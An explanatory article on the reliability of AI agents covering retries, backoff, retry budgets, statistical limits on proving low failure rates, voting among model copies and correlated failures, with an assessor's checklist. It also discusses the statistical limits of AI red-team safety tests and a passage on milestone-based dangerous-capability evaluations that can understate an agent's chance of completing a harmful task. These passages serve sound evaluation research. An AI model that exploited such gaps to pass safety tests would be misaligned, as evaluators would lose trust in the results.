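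For changes inside a database, Gray recommended transactions, which undo all the steps of an unfinished operation so that it can start again cleanly. A transaction can't undo a sent email or a public post, so retrying one safely requires either a key that identifies duplicate requests or a person's decision.

### When everyone retries at once

Retries can also prolong the failure that caused them. If a service slows down and every client tries three times, the load can triple just when the service can handle least. The effect multiplies across layers of software, so if three layers each make three tries, one user request can become 27 at the bottom.

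*ContinuityBench* (2026) reports this problem in a test of switching from one model provider to another. A hundred simultaneous conversations moved to the backup provider and exceeded its rate limit. The paper describes how such a failure sustains itself when the limit is, say, 15 requests a minute and every client waits exactly two seconds before trying again. A hundred clients would then send up to 3,000 requests a minute. The overload in the test crashed the system. The fix was exponential backoff, in which the wait grows after each failure, and jitter, which makes each wait partly random so that the clients don't all return together.

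Backoff and jitter spread retries out but don't limit their total. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a retry budget, which caps retries as a share of all traffic. With a budget of 10%, retries add only a tenth to the normal load, even in a complete outage. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) proposes adjusting the budget to the failure rate and having an overloaded service signal the layers above it to cut their retries immediately. If the overload lasts, budgets still allow retries that have little chance of success, whereas *RetryGuard* (2025) switches retries off until the overload ends.

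### Retry, switch or stop

The owner can use past runs to decide how many tries to allow. In the example with varying difficulty, a second try succeeds 45% of the time and a third 30%. If another model solves 35% of the tasks that the first model has failed twice, and costs about the same, the agent should retry once and then switch models.

The following rule draws on the error types of Woo and colleagues and the evidence on repeated actions:

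1. **Check for effects first.** If the action may already have happened, resend it only with the same key. Without a key, look up the result once any known delay has passed. If there is no known limit on the delay, or no way to look, ask a person.
2. **Retry the same call** if the error is temporary, such as a rate limit or a dropped connection. Wait longer after each failure, add a random delay and stay within the retry budget.
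3. **Change the call** if the error names what is wrong, such as a missing value.
4. **Try once more from a fresh context** if the output is wrong for no clear reason, and include a short description of the failure. If that fails too, switch to another method or model as soon as past runs show that it has a better chance.
5. **Stop and ask a person** if the agent lacks permission, if the second method also fails, or if another mistake would cost more than a success is worth. Tell the person what the agent tried and which actions may already have taken effect.

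## Checking a claim that nines were added

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a long run of trials without a failure. If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, it gets through n trials cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean trials, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

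3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule of three to AI safety tests and credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983. A result with no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench safety test, shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.57%. It barely distinguishes a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, favouring the lower rate by odds of only 1.3 to 1.

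In the running example, each step may fail once in 10,000 times, so the agent's owner needs about 30,000 clean steps, or 300 complete jobs. Counting jobs is better because 300 clean jobs show directly that the job fails less than 1% of the time, whether or not its steps fail independently.

If some trials fail, the owner needs more of them to support the same claim:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
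|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

A system that just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the system misses the target, and an owner who wants to pass the first time needs a system that does better than the target.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe the same limit in another way in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer initially knows nothing about a program's failure rate and sees it run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running for as long again before its first failure. They also warn that only a long clean run after a repair can show that the repair hasn't introduced a new fault. An owner who changes the prompt after a failure can't simply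 add the earlier clean trials to the later ones.

### Which runs count as trials

Repeated runs of one test case are not independent trials of the agent's whole job. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a release test for business agents that runs each case three to five times and requires every run to pass where safety is at stake. This is a sensible way to catch unreliable behaviour, but five passes on one case show only, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails that case less than 45% of the time. If 100 cases all pass five times and the 500 runs are independent, the failure rate is below 0.6% at the same confidence. If each case always passes or always fails, there are only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3%.

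*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers count different things when they report results at or near zero. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A 0% reported without the number of trials is even harder to interpret, because it could mean none out of ten, or four out of 1,000 rounded down.

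Checking a claim that someone added a nine also requires measuring the old system. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, replays the same faults for each design it compares and looks at the cases where one design did damage and the other didn't. This keeps an easier set of cases from looking like a better design.

### Multiplying the failure rates of the copies

Testing each copy separately and multiplying the failure rates takes far fewer than 30,000 clean trials, but it assumes that the copies fail independently. If they do, three copies with a perfect voter meet the agent's target when each fails at most 0.58% of the time. By the rule of three, about 520 clean steps per copy are enough to show a failure rate that low.

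But if the copies have a common shock with r = 0.1, the vote fails about once in 1,500 steps, and the job succeeds 93.5% of the time instead of 99%. Testing each copy separately would give the same results in both cases.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether testing can confirm the reliability of systems on which lives depend, such as flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, which gives a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units. One failure is also too few for a sound conclusion. In their 1991 paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they calculate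 that distinguishing this system from one ten times worse would take 342 years, even with 10,000 units.

The calculated reliability of a voting system can depend heavily on the assumption that its software versions fail independently. If three versions each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of a failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli can only place that chance between zero and about one in 100, so the assumption accounts for up to six of the eight nines.

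Testing the assumption that versions fail independently takes as long as testing the system. Anyone who claims a very low failure rate for a three-way vote must show that joint failures are at least as rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate for the vote more than 300 times too low.

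Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can show that programs don't fail independently if joint failures are frequent enough to observe. They can't confirm independence for much more reliable programs, because a test without joint failures may have been too short. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, their billion-mission target needs only about 16 days of testing. The exception doesn't cover flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

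It does not help most agents either, but their targets are usually much lower. The owner in the example can test the voted system directly with 30,000 steps and 90,000 model calls, and does not need to multiply. But confirming the seven-copy vote's ideal failure rate of about one in three million would take about nine million clean steps.

The same shortcut appears in tests of whether an AI agent could carry out a dangerous task. Evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one, and combine the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on the agent's chance of completing the whole task when it fails every such test. The limits hold only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher than its chance in the test, whatever happened earlier. Suppose a hidden condition makes every attempt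 succeed in 1% of campaigns, and all attempts fail otherwise. Each milestone then has a 1% chance of success. Multiplying the chances for two milestones gives 0.01%, but the agent completes both in 1% of campaigns.

### Weaker claims from other evidence

An assessor who can't test a system for long enough may have other grounds for confidence in it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. Their work grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One uses complex software and is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The other is so simple that it may have no design faults.

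Littlewood and Rushby multiply the complex system's failure rate by the probability that the simple one contains any fault. Whether a program contains a fault doesn't depend on the input it receives. Given these two probabilities, whether the complex system fails on a particular demand is therefore independent of whether the simple one is faulty. Eckhardt and Lee showed that the failures of two systems can't be assumed independent given only their failure rates.

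In their example, the complex system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1% chance of containing a fault. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both, such as a mistaken safety requirement, for a total of about two in 100,000. Formal proof can support the claim about the simple system, but it can't show that the requirement was right.

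An agent's owner could use this argument for a spending limit enforced by a few lines of code. The model may sometimes try to exceed the limit, but it succeeds only if the code is faulty or the limit is wrong. The argument wouldn't help if a second language model enforced the limit, because nobody could plausibly call that model free of faults.

Assessors are also uncertain about the numbers they multiply. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for this, "multiply the claims and add the doubts." If an assessor is 95% sure of one figure and 90% sure of the other, they can be at least 85% sure of the product.

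A system's past operation can also support a claim. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* (pfd is the probability of failure on demand) starts from a cautious estimate for a system with two different versions and revises it as the system handles demands without failing. A developer's record with other products is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a method that has succeeded on all of ten similar projects has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next, if the assessor knew nothing beforehand. Past projects also can't show how often two particular versions will fail together, which limits how much diversity can support a claim.

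How far such arguments can go depends on the system. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject any single numerical limit for all systems. They note that cheap computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt is often whether the test equipment and the expected results are correct.

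### Keeping the copies, the voter and shared causes apart

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, published in November, tried to build a reliability claim for a voting system from separate estimates of its parts. If v is the probability that the voter fails, then

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two copies fail).

With the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers use to account for shared causes of failure, the assessor can vary the voter's reliability and the rate of shared failures separately.

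They tested this on an agent that reads pages from the European Chemicals Agency and lists a substance's official hazard statements. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. The estimates below assume that 80% of the substances in real use have several hazard statements:

| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
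| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 34% to 38% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from the voted results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote masked 36 of the 37 failures by single models. It failed once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models both had to report a hazard statement for it to count, and Qwen omitted one. The calculation had left out this fallback rule, so it did not account for this failure.

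Even so, the vote was not clearly better than GPT-5-mini, which never failed. The voter's reliability also mattered a good deal. The table assumes the voter fails 0.1% of the time. If it failed 5% of the time, the lower estimate of the vote's failure rate would rise to 8.3%, about the same as for Gemini alone.

The 90 runs are much weaker evidence on correlation than their number suggests, because each model's failures were confined to a few substances. If failures had been independent, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together about three times, but they never did. All of Gemini's failures were on one substance and all of Qwen's were on three others, and all four were among the seven substances with several hazard statements. Even if the models' difficulties were unrelated, there was a 4 in 7 chance that Gemini's substance would not be one of Qwen's three. If it had been one of those three,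 the vote would have failed about seven more times.

Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that the effective number of trials is between 9 and 267. For GPT-5-mini, 90 independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3%, while nine would put it only below 28%. Their model of shared causes includes causes that make all three models fail, but not one that makes only Gemini and Qwen fail, which would be enough to lose the vote.

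### Wrong labels and easy cases

An assessor can't use a benchmark with 1% wrong labels to certify 99.9% reliability if they know the number of wrong labels only roughly. In 10,000 cases, 100 labels would be wrong, so a perfect agent would appear to fail 100 times. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time would appear to fail about 110 times, and the difference of 10 could be an error in the assessor's estimate of the number of wrong labels.

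A score of 99.9% on this benchmark would be a bad sign. If each case has one right answer, the agent must have matched at least 90 of the 100 wrong labels, so its true failure rate is at least 0.9%. This could happen if the agent had seen the labels in training, or if a similar model had written them.

Checking every recorded failure by hand finds wrong labels where the agent's answer differed from the label, but misses those where the agent gave the same wrong answer. The assessor should also check a random sample of the passes. If 3,000 sampled passes contain no mistakes, the rule of three gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of all passes are wrong.

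Test cases that are easier than real use can hide shared failures even when every label is right. In the earlier example where one step in ten is hard, a three-way vote fails on 0.28% of steps. Suppose the test set has only one hard step in 100, perhaps because its makers removed ambiguous cases. The vote then fails on 0.028% of test steps, so it looks one nine better than it is. A test of 1,000 steps would show no failed votes about 75% of the time, compared with about 6% for 1,000 steps of real use.

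The safest remedy is to draw test cases at random from real jobs and keep the awkward ones. If hard cases are rare, the owner can test more of them and then weight each class's results by its share of real use.

### The assessor's checklist

Suppose a supplier says that three-way voting has cut the failure rate of an agent's steps from 1% to 0.01%. An assessor should ask for the following:

1. What counts as a failure, in a definition written before the test. It should cover timeouts, votes without a majority and requests for human help as well as wrong answers. An agent that stops for help on 2% of steps may rarely be wrong, but it can't finish long jobs unattended.
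2. The number of trials and their conditions: how many different cases there were, how many times each one ran, who chose them, how accurate the labels are, and what has changed since. Without 30,000 independent clean trials, or more trials with a few failures, the test alone doesn't support 0.01% with 95% confidence.
3. The joint failures observed when all copies ran on the same cases, including the number of cases on which a majority failed. If the supplier has only separate failure rates for the copies, 0.01% is a calculation that assumes independence.
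4. The failures of the voter or verifier itself. The test should include ties, badly formatted answers and lost calls. For a verifier, the assessor needs the share of the agent's own errors that it accepted.
5. What the copies share, such as the model, prompt, documents, tools and servers, and whether the voter or the answer key depends on any of the same things.
6. A comparison with the best single component at equal cost, on the same cases. Votes among language models have often failed to beat the best model in the group, so an improvement over the average model is not enough. The supplier should also show what the best model achieves when it can spend the whole budget on longer thinking or a check and a retry.
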